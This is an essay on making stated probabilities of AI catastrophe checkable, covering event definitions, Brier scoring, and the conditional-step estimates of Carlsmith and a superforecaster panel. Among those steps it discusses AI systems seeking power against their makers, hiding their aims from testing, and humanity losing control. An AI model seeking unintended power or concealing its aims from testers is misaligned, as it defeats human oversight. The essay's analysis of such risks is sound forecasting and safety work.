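# How to make stated probabilities of AI catastrophe checkable and accountable

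## Why a stated probability of AI catastrophe is hard to check

Many people who work on or write about artificial intelligence give a probability that it will cause a disaster for all of humanity. This number is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and the people who quote one often don't define doom. Some mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). A catastrophe probability is a more careful version, in which a person or group states the chance that AI will cause a defined large-scale disaster by a given date.

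Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe differ enormously. Scribner lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and, at the low end, Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Nobody can settle this disagreement by measurement, as they could with most quantities, so forecasters and researchers have proposed ways to open these estimates to criticism long before any catastrophe.

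An exchange in September 2026 showed the need for checkable probabilities of AI catastrophe. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put his own figure at ">10%" within the next decade. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). GDN Online reported that he called the risk from existing models low but worried about technology that might soon begin to improve itself.

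Researchers had given figures like 10% before. Nolan recalls that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical respondent gave 5% to extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question specified a loss of control over advanced AI. This time the figure reached a new audience. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that many observers took the post for a blunder or for "fear marketing" ahead of a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The article also offers a kinder reading, that people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. Outsiders heard something more like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

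The engineer Jake Gold (2026) argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence, but that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no data, model or observation behind them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called such a probability "a hunch with a percent sign". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who puts the probability at 10% to 20%, had conceded to CNN a month earlier that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

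Still, people who have to make decisions continue to use these probabilities. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he does not know how worried to be. But he reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, which is an argument for joining the effort. This argument doesn't require an exact probability of extinction, but the probability must be at least 0.1%.

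### What the post left out

Hubinger's sentence is better than most such statements because it specifies an event, the death of all humans, and a deadline. Even so, a reader who wanted to examine the figure could have made little progress.

GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not explain how AI systems would wipe people out. One reader may doubt that AI will soon improve itself, and another may doubt that even a hostile AI could reach every person on Earth. Neither can tell whether Hubinger has already allowed for the objection, or how much lower his probability would be if he accepted it.

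The ">10%" in Hubinger's sentence also has no upper bound, so it fits a belief of 11% or of 95%. It is consistent with two of the well-known p(doom)s that Shendruk tabulates: over 80% for Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and over 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

A reader given only a probability can't tell what evidence would raise or lower it, or what it was a year earlier. An author who says 10% may have become more worried, up from 2%, or less worried, down from 40%. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), by contrast, the blogger Liam Robins gives the previous year's estimate, 3.38%, and explains why it rose. The two decimal places are hard to take seriously, but readers can dispute the reasons given.

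The figure also changed as others reported it, and each change made it a different forecast. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, gave the figure as "10%" instead of "more than 10%", and the summary beneath it added the condition "without proper safeguards". Shendruk quoted the post correctly but then moved its deadline to 2030.

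### Probability as degree of belief

Gold complains that such numbers are "subjective credences", and the description is accurate. An insurer's probability of a house fire is roughly a frequency, the share of similar houses that burn in a year. The other common meaning of probability is degree of belief, which is how strongly a particular person expects something, on a scale from 0 to 1. One traditional way to measure it uses bets. If someone thinks 10 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, their degree of belief in that event is 10%. People can have degrees of belief about things that have never happened, such as human extinction.

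Degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability, even where no data exist. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 1, and an event can't be less probable than a narrower event it includes. So a person who gives 10% to extinction by 2036 must give at least 10% to extinction by 2050. They must also give at least 10% to existential catastrophe by 2036, since existential catastrophe means either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Someone who knows nothing about AI can check whether a person's stated probabilities break these rules.

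A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened. It is related to the chance of both events by P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined that company's board the day after Coxon's post, put his warning in conditional form. Axios quotes him as writing that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects a permanent loss of control, and "If that happens then most people could die." Someone who is confident that developers will solve alignment first can agree with both statements and still expect no disaster.

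Confusing a conditional probability with an overall one changes the forecast a good deal. Maxwell's version is a 10% chance of catastrophe without proper safeguards. If there is a 50% chance that the world lacks such safeguards, and if having them would remove the danger completely, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.10, or 5%, which is half the minimum Hubinger stated.

### How forecasters score ordinary forecasts

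The established way to test degrees of belief about everyday questions is to wait for the outcomes and score the stated probabilities against them. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June and a 30% chance that a government will fall by December, and both happen. The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The first forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, for an average of 0.265. Someone who said 50% both times would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. Two forecasts prove very little, but over a few hundred, luck mostly averages out. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*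 (Harford, 2026) reports that superforecasters, generalists whom researchers pick for their record of accuracy on short-term questions, do as well on one index of accuracy as someone who gives 68.9% to events that all happen and 31.1% to events that never do. That works out at a Brier score of about 0.10.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability of an event is p but states q, the forecaster should expect a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², where the first term covers the event happening and the second covers it not happening. This sum is smallest when q equals p, so overstating or understating the probability makes the expected score worse.

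### Why scoring fails for extinction

The most obvious problem is the delay before a forecast can be checked. Hubinger's ten-year horizon is short for this subject, where many forecasts run to 2100, but anyone who has to regulate AI or invest in it next year can't wait that long.

Extinction would also leave nobody to score the forecast. The first term in the formula above covers the case in which the event happens, so it drops out. The remaining term, (1 − p)q², is smallest when q is zero, whatever p is. A forecaster who wants a good reputation if humanity survives therefore does best to announce that the risk is zero, even while privately believing it is 40%. The same rule that encourages honest forecasts of interest rates would encourage false reassurance about extinction. The betting ticket fails for the same reason, since a dollar is worth nothing to a dead ticket-holder. Forecasts of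 disasters that leave survivors avoid this problem, but not the others.

Surviving to 2036 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gave a 10% probability of catastrophe by then and another gave 1%. The first gave survival a probability of 0.90 and the second gave it 0.99, so survival favours the second by a ratio of 1.1 to 1. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would, after a decade, think the second about 52% likely to be right. The forecasters' Brier scores would be 0.01 and 0.0001, both close to the perfect score of 0.

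A single outcome cannot refute a 10% forecast, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen and usually do not. Forecasters normally get around this by checking many forecasts together. If someone gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten should occur. Human extinction can happen only once, so a forecast of it cannot be checked by repetition. A forecast of ">10%" also cannot be given a Brier score, because the formula needs a single probability.

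### Checkable estimates and accountable authors

Critics who can't wait to see whether a catastrophe happens have to judge an estimate by what they can examine now. An estimate is checkable if an outsider can test its parts, its consistency and its implications. The parts are the steps in the reasoning behind the number, some of which concern things people can investigate today. An estimate is consistent if it obeys the rules of probability and agrees with the author's other statements. Its implications are the other things the author should expect if the estimate is right, some of them as soon as next year.

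Someone who states a probability is accountable if the result of testing it has consequences for them, such as gaining or losing money or professional standing, or having to publish a correction. People often confuse accountability with checkability, but either can exist without the other. Robins invites readers to pick an argument apart, but publishing an argument does not by itself penalize an author whose reasons turn out to be bad.

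Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026), and said that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but he would have given up the same shares if his warning were mistaken, so it isn't evidence that the warning was accurate. The warning was also hard to test. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, gave him credit for giving up the shares but complained that he had offered no proof and no specific examples.

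Forecasters can also be rewarded without being accurate. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives the example of Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century economic forecaster. His forecasts were not especially good, but he succeeded by heavily advertising the ones that had come true.

### Where the practices come from

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did the most to create demand for forecasts that can be scored. According to Harford, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed at a basic level about how the cold war was going, so he began to collect verifiable predictions from experts and wait for the results. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reported that the experts did barely better than random guessing. Part of the problem was vagueness. A warning that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis can hardly fail, because it has no deadline and doesn't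 define a crisis. Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a date and wait. Harford notes that waiting is not a satisfactory way to check a forecast that all humans will die.

A second source of difficulty does not depend on waiting for the outcome. "Reasoning Transparency" (Muehlhauser, 2017), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts from a reader's need to know how much an analysis should change their mind. It advises authors to open with a summary, show which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and why. Readers also want to know what could change the author's mind.

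Muehlhauser's examples, from insomnia research and solar storms, show that some of this openness takes little effort. After calling a list of research reviews "fairly complete", he added in a footnote that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five of a specified kind, which anyone with a library could test. He also quoted two sentences in which his colleague David Roodman reported raising an estimate of the chance of an extreme solar storm from 0.33% to 0.70% per decade and widening the 95% confidence interval from 0–4.0% to 0–11.6%. Muehlhauser did not claim that openness makes a guess accurate, and he thought the most thorough version, a charity review with 125 endnotes, took more effort than it was worth for most analysts.

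Applied to AI catastrophe, the two approaches yield six practices:

1. Define the event and give it a date, precisely enough for strangers to agree on whether it has happened.
2. Publish the conditional steps behind the number, with a probability for each, so that a critic can dispute one of them and see what follows.
3. Give a range, with a lower and an upper figure, and say what the two figures bound.
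4. Say in advance what evidence would move the estimate, in which direction and roughly how far.
5. Keep an update log, a public and dated record of each estimate, what changed it and by how much.
6. Attach some resolvable forecasts, meaning forecasts with a date and a rule by which anyone can later say whether they came true, about nearer events that bear on the catastrophe.

Gold advises authors to explain in public how things could go wrong, without giving a probability.

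## Deciding whether to give a number, and defining the event

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), an older essay, gives a fuller defence of Gold's advice to warn people without giving a probability. It argues that a government that restricts what people may do because of a forecast has to justify that forecast to people who doubt it. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to do so. A forecaster can count similar past cases (a reference class), as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, or calculate from a tested theory. Failing both, a forecaster can offer a personal judgement and point to a good record on other questions.

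Asteroid risk illustrates the first two methods. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to how often large ones occur, and data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable evidence for AI. People have tried using extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

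Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried to use past cases to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI by 2070. The estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one chooses and combines the cases. The highest estimate makes it hard to call the danger imaginary, but it is more than 1,600 times the lowest, so the result still depends mostly on the forecaster's intuition.

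Experienced people also disagree. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave 3% to extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or higher, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor could not distinguish from zero on the graph. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion.

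### Can a good record settle it?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' scores can't show whether they exaggerate small risks, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes the exaggeration. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Their average Brier scores differ by something like 0.01³, or one in a million. Luck moves the scores far more, so finding out which forecaster was better would take on the order of a trillion questions.

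However, the trillion comes from mixing rare events with common ones, and a tester who suspected exaggeration would ask only about rare ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. The forecasts imply that about three will happen, but almost certainly none will. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester can therefore detect the habit with a few hundred well-chosen questions, but can't use them to establish whether someone who is accurate about other rare events is also accurate about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly point out that if someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it.

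They also suspect that the published numbers are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it, and giving a high p(doom) can be a way to show that one belongs among those who do. They add that the logarithmic score, another popular scoring rule, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher number. That incentive could work only for disasters that some people survive.

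### Yudkowsky's alternative question

Yudkowsky is far more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor, but he also dislikes p(doom). *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post, reprints his complaints. He argues that most people lack the training to express such a number meaningfully, that turning an intuition into a percentage may distort it, and that people treat the number like a star sign in conversation. He also wants any probability of doom to depend on what people do about it, and notes that people with the same number may have very different models of the world.

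For example, suppose two people both say 10%. One thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by 2050 and would then have a 50% chance of causing a disaster. The other is certain it will arrive by then and thinks the chance of disaster is 10%. If it arrives, the first person should raise their estimate to 50%, while the second should stay at 10%.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction than ask for a probability. Two readers of the LessWrong post found this question no clearer. One asked whether he meant a UN treaty, American regulation, or a policy that the heads of the AI companies would adopt. The other asked whether a policy "prevents" extinction if it leaves a 10% chance, or a 1% chance. A third reader thought the second question was pedantic, since nobody who asks how to fix a door wants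 to hear the probability that a new hinge will work. But people know how doors behave, whereas to say which policy is sufficient for AI, they need some idea of the probability of extinction that would remain and of the probability that is tolerable.

Harford suspects that people make up a number because keeping all the considerations in mind is vexing. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues more specifically that a phrase like "15% chance of extinction" combines things researchers can find out, such as when AI models deceive people or how often a particular alignment technique fails, with a series of judgements about things that have never happened. The reader can't then separate the findings from the judgements. This is a good reason to publish what went into the number, but less of a reason to withhold the number.

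### What people say instead

People who don't give a number usually use an adjective instead. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" but also that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). A listener could take that to mean a 2% risk or a 30% risk.

Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor tell this story to show that people interpret the same number very differently. They think 15% is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. But they could see the disagreement because Khan gave a number. If she had only called her views techno-optimistic, they might have assumed she agreed with them.

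Decisions also imply something about the probability, even if nobody states it. Suppose a proposed rule would cause one million deaths by delaying useful medical AI, but would halve the chance of a disaster that kills 800 million people, roughly a tenth of humanity. If the chance of the disaster without the rule is p, the rule saves 0.5 × p × 800 million lives on average, which is more than one million whenever p is above 0.25%. A legislator who accepts the other figures, cares only about the expected number of lives, and votes against the rule is acting as if p were below 0.25%. We can't tell from the vote whether the legislator believes p is 0.2% or zero, so this argument supports stating a rough bound more than an exact figure.

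Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation. When billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, and they think it unwise to take such measures based on a guess. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that these policies should also be good if the risk is high. The reader added that Narayanan and Kapoor are sure that restricting AI is unnecessary, but people who can't estimate the risk have no basis for being sure of that. The reply seems right, because not knowing a probability is no evidence that it is low.

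The two sides disagree less about publishing forecasts than the essay's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, but to explain clearly the process and evidence behind each forecast. They praise the 2022 tournament for doing this, and would have policymakers ignore surveys that merely average researchers' answers. An author who can't give such an explanation can decline to give a number, as the AI researcher Neel Nanda did, according to the LessWrong post, when an interviewer asked for his p(doom). Nanda declined because he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and said that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. If an author can explain the forecast, giving the number helps readers who have a decision to make, provided they can tell what event it refers to.

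### How a number changes meaning in retelling

At a conference in Washington in September 2025, Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for his p(doom). Axios reported on 17 September that Amodei said "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He gave no date. The two chances add up to 100%, so taken literally they leave no room for a middling future, and the 25% has to include everything short of a great success.

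Axios began to narrow the event in the same report, explaining p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". In TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, the phrase covered threats to "societal systems", badly misused AI and existential risks. Windows Central linked the 25% to job losses in its title and to "AI dooming us all" in its text.

A year later, writers were still changing the meaning of Amodei's remark. Axios quoted his words accurately but set them beside Hinton's 10% to 20% for human extinction, as further evidence that Hubinger's position was a common one. Shendruk defined p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and listed Amodei under it at 10–25%. Scribner gave the same range for "a catastrophic outcome", and Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, for "something bad happening". The journalists don't deserve much blame, since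 Amodei had left them to decide what "badly" meant. The difference is large, though. If one in five of his bad futures involved extinction, his probability of extinction would be 5%.

Hubinger's deadline also moved, from September 2036, when his "next decade" ends, to 2030. Less than two weeks after he gave his estimate, the summary of an Irish Times column, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), put the odds on humans still existing by 2030 at "almost 90 per cent". The columnist may have combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline, the end of the decade.

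If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about a 22% chance over ten years. Hubinger was worried about future systems, so more of the risk falls in the later years and the column's version is even further from his.

Authors can't stop people from quoting a probability without its event and date, but they can make it harder by putting all three in one sentence, so that anyone who wants to leave out the event or date has to cut the sentence. The definition can be short. Gowers used a single parenthesis to explain that by "the probability of x-risk" he meant the probability of extinction by AI.

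### Fixing the event

Suppose a forecaster, Nora, wants to publish a 6% probability that AI will be the proximate cause of death for at least 10% of people by the end of 2050, assuming no international halt to AI development. If she changed the causal requirement, the death threshold, the deadline or the assumption about a halt, she would need a different number.

**The event.** Nora could have chosen human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control. Many statements don't separate such events. Samuel Marks, who works on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). But forecasters can give these events very different probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave 0.38% to extinction from AI by 2100, but 2.13% to an AI catastrophe that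 kills more than 10% of people. The median AI expert gave 3% and 12%. Freitas Groff found a wider gap for loss of control. The average probability was roughly 0.03% to 4% for extinction, and roughly 16% to 26% for AI coming to control the resources that humans control now.

Nora defined the event by deaths because people can count them, while nobody in 2050 could confirm that a loss of control was permanent. The drawback is that her definition leaves out a future in which AI systems take over and kill few people, which would be an existential catastrophe on most definitions. A reader who cares about extinction can still convert her figure. If the reader thinks that one in four disasters that meet her definition would kill everyone, the probability of extinction from such a disaster is 0.06 × 0.25, or 1.5%.

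She also needs a time limit on the deaths themselves. About 60 million people die every year, so well over 10% of those now alive will die by 2050 even if AI kills no one. And if AI raised death rates slightly for decades, nobody could tell how many deaths it had caused. The tournament required the deaths to fall within five years, and Nora copies that rule.

**The cause.** Proximate cause is a legal term for a cause close enough to a harm to carry responsibility for it. The phrase doesn't settle every case, so Nora gives examples. She counts deaths that AI systems cause by their own actions, and deaths from a weapon that people could not have made without an AI system's help. She doesn't count a nuclear war that people start and fight in the usual way, even if the countries are competing over AI. Suppose a reader would count such a war and gives it a 2% chance by 2050. If the two disasters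 are mutually exclusive, the reader can add that 2% to Nora's 6% to get 8%.

**The deadline.** The same belief can produce a reassuring or an alarming headline, depending on the deadline. If the risk were the same every year from the end of 2026, a 6% probability of catastrophe by the end of 2050 would correspond to about 2.5% by the end of 2036 and about 17% by the end of 2100. Few forecasters think the risk is constant, so readers should not convert a real estimate this way without asking its author. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100, which puts very little of the risk in the early years. An author with a view about timing can avoid the problem by publishing figures for two dates.

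Some authors give the probability of AI catastrophe if the world carries on roughly as it is, and others allow for the chance that governments step in. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt AI development, says how likely extinction is "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response". That estimate is the institute's forecast of what will happen only if the institute is certain that no such response will come.

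Nora's 6% is conditional in the same way. A reader who gives an international halt a 20% chance and thinks it would cut the probability of catastrophe to 1% can calculate an overall probability of 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.05, or 5%. If Nora had published only the 5%, a reader who thought a halt much more likely could not have adjusted it.

The condition has to be something people can observe. "If nobody works on safety" would be useless because it would never be met. As another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, companies make their AI systems controllable as a normal part of building a product. A participant in the LessWrong discussion raised a similar problem with asking what would happen if companies built superintelligence with present techniques. Companies will use whatever techniques exist at the time, so the answer may greatly overstate the danger. Nora assumes that ordinary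 safety work and national laws continue. She defines a halt as an agreement, in force in both the United States and China, that stops companies from training more capable systems.

The order of events also matters, so Nora's condition is that no halt is in force before the disaster begins. A disaster in 2040 might well frighten governments into a halt in 2041. The condition "no halt by the end of 2050" would exclude that case, even though it is the kind she is trying to forecast.

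**Whose view the number expresses.** A forecaster whose own reasoning gives 6% may lower her figure in deference to well-informed people who say 1%. Both numbers are legitimate, but a reader who mistakes an adjusted figure for an independent one will count some opinions twice. Suppose Nora's own reasoning gives 6% and a colleague's gives 2%. A reader who weighs them equally gets 4%. If the colleague has already moved halfway towards Nora and publishes 4%, a reader who averages the published figures gets 5%, which gives Nora's opinion three-quarters of the weight. Nora therefore says that her 6% comes from her own reasoning, before any adjustment towards other people's views.

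All this takes her about a page. She expects most people to quote only one line, so she writes that line herself: a 6% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050, if no international halt comes first.

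## Breaking the estimate into conditional steps

Readers can see from Nora's line what she is forecasting, but not why they should believe it. A critic who finds 6% absurd can only say so. If she splits the estimate into conditional steps, which is called decomposition, the critic can dispute individual steps.

It relies on the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities. If a catastrophe requires A, B, C and D all to happen, then

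P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

The rule holds for any events, related or not, as long as each probability assumes that every earlier step has already happened.

A forecaster should first write down a direct guess at the final probability and set it aside. The forecaster then lists the steps leading to the catastrophe in the order they would happen, and estimates the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones have happened. The forecaster multiplies these probabilities together, adds the probability of reaching the catastrophe some other way, and compares the total with the direct guess.

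### Nora's four steps

Nora's main path to catastrophe, still assuming no international halt, has four steps:

1. By the end of 2050, someone builds AI systems that can do, without human help, nearly all the work by which people gain and keep power, such as running companies, planning wars and doing research (80%).
2. If so, developers put into use some systems that seek power in ways nobody intended (30%).
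3. If so, people fail to contain these systems and lose control to them (40%).
4. If so, at least a tenth of humanity dies as a result within five years, and before the end of 2050 (50%).

The product is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.048, or 4.8%.

The words "if so" matter most in the third step. Without that condition, Nora would have put the chance that people fail to contain a power-seeking AI system at 20%. But step 3 assumes that developers have already released such systems, either because their tests missed the problem or because competition pushed them to go ahead anyway. People who have made that mistake are more likely to make the next one, so she says 40%. If she had used 20%, the product would have been 2.4% instead of 4.8%.

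Her definition of the catastrophe also covers deaths from weapons that people could not have made without an AI system's help, which could happen without any power-seeking AI. She assigns a total probability of 1.2% to catastrophes in which at least one of her four steps does not happen. These don't overlap with the catastrophes in which all four steps happen, so she can add the 1.2% to the 4.8% she gives those, for a total of 6%.

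The lowest step has the largest effect on the total when people disagree by a given number of percentage points, as they usually do. Adding ten points to step 2 raises the 4.8% by 1.6 points, while adding ten points to step 1 raises it by only 0.6, although doubling any step would double the total. Step 2 also has the most room to rise. A reader who otherwise agrees with Nora gets 7.2% if certain that powerful AI will arrive by 2050, and 17.2% if certain instead that developers would release power-seeking systems. Someone trying to change Nora's mind would therefore do better to focus on what developers will release than on when powerful AI will arrive.

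Before she began, Nora wrote down a direct guess of 10%. The gap between that and her 6% bothered her until she noticed that her first three steps multiply to 9.6%. She had been picturing a loss of control, for which 10% was a reasonable guess, and had forgotten that she expected half of such losses to kill less than a tenth of humanity. She therefore keeps the 6%. If she had found no explanation for the gap, she should have published both figures.

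### Carlsmith's six steps

The main model for this kind of estimate is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), from Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith used six steps, which he called premises, to estimate the probability that AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

Carlsmith put the chance at 65% that people would be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would do for them. Given that, he put the chance of strong incentives to build them at 80%, leaving 20% for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised programs might do the same jobs. The third step was that systems that don't seek unintended power would be much harder to build than ones that do but still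 look attractive to use. He gave this 40% and found it hard to think about. Researchers would have fifty years to work on the problem, and he expected ordinary testing to catch many faults, but a system might also hide its aims or be so profitable that companies would use it despite the risk.

If all that was true, he thought it 65% likely that some of these systems would seek power in ways that did more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina. He gave a 40% chance that the damage would then grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power, since a trillion-dollar disaster is still far from that and might frighten people into acting. If humanity did lose power that way, he thought it 95% likely to be an existential catastrophe.

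The six figures multiply to 5.1%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit every step. He left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, but Nora's 1.2% includes them, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

He also warned that his steps were too loosely worded for a prediction market (a market in which people bet on future events). For instance, he gave no test for "much harder". A superforecaster who later reviewed the argument gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness", one of the properties in the first step, could mean two things.

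In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the steps. If he had become certain of the first step and left the others unchanged, the product would have been 7.9%, and adding his extra point or two would still have put the total just under 10%. So he must have become more worried about at least one later step, or about the paths that the steps leave out. Readers can't tell which, and someone who had objected to his 40% for the third step can't tell whether he has moved closer to their view or further from it. An author who revises a total should also revise the figures for the steps.

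### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, asked a panel of them to review Carlsmith's argument and give their own probabilities for its premises. They worked alone at first, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table compares the panel's probabilities with his original ones and shows the running product after each step.

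| Step | 2021 report | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build the systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Unintended power-seeking costs over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Nearly all of humanity loses power for good | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
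| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

After three steps, the superforecasters' cumulative probability is twice Carlsmith's. After four, theirs is 10% and his is 14%, so both think there is a real chance of AI systems doing more than a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power. They disagree about whether such damage would grow into an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives that a 38% chance (0.40 × 0.95), and the superforecasters give it 2% (0.05 × 0.40).

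The superforecasters gave a lower total probability of catastrophe than Carlsmith, even though they put higher probabilities on powerful AI arriving and on safety being hard. The totals alone don't show this, and someone who saw only them might have guessed that the superforecasters expected powerful AI to arrive late or to be easy to make safe. It is more useful to argue with them about whether people could recover from a very bad AI disaster.

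Part of the gap is about values. Carlsmith considers the last step largely a matter of philosophy, because it depends on how good a future run by AI systems would be, so he sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. But even if the panel had accepted his 95% for that step, its probabilities would have multiplied to only 0.5%.

The panel's overall figure for all six steps being true is 1%, about five times the product of its figures for the individual steps, as Carlsmith points out. This mismatch can arise even if everyone multiplied correctly, because each published figure is a median (the middle answer when all the answers are put in order), and the product of the medians for each step need not equal the median for all six together.

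Multiplying a panel's median answers to each step can give a different result from the median of the panelists' own totals. Suppose Ann gives 90% to the first of two steps and 20% to the second, Ben gives 20% and then 90%, and Carla gives 20% to both. Their totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median total is 18%. But the median answer to each step is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%, less than a quarter of the median total, even though all three panelists calculated their own totals correctly. With different answers, the product of the medians can be higher than the median total.

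Individual forecasters may also have contributed to the mismatch by giving a direct answer higher than the product of their own steps. The organisers suspected this and asked each forecaster whether the two differed, and in which direction. Carlsmith doesn't say how much of the gap each cause explains. Whatever the cause, anyone quoting the panel should quote 1%, because that is its answer to the question, and use the step figures only to find out where people disagree.

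Readers can also check whether the panel's other answers are consistent. The panel gave an 80% chance that the systems in Carlsmith's first step will be possible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) by then. These answers don't contradict each other because the definitions differ, though Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to explain such a large gap. The panel also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying this by the 40% gives 2.4%, which is compatible with 1% by 2070 because the later deadline allows another 130 years.

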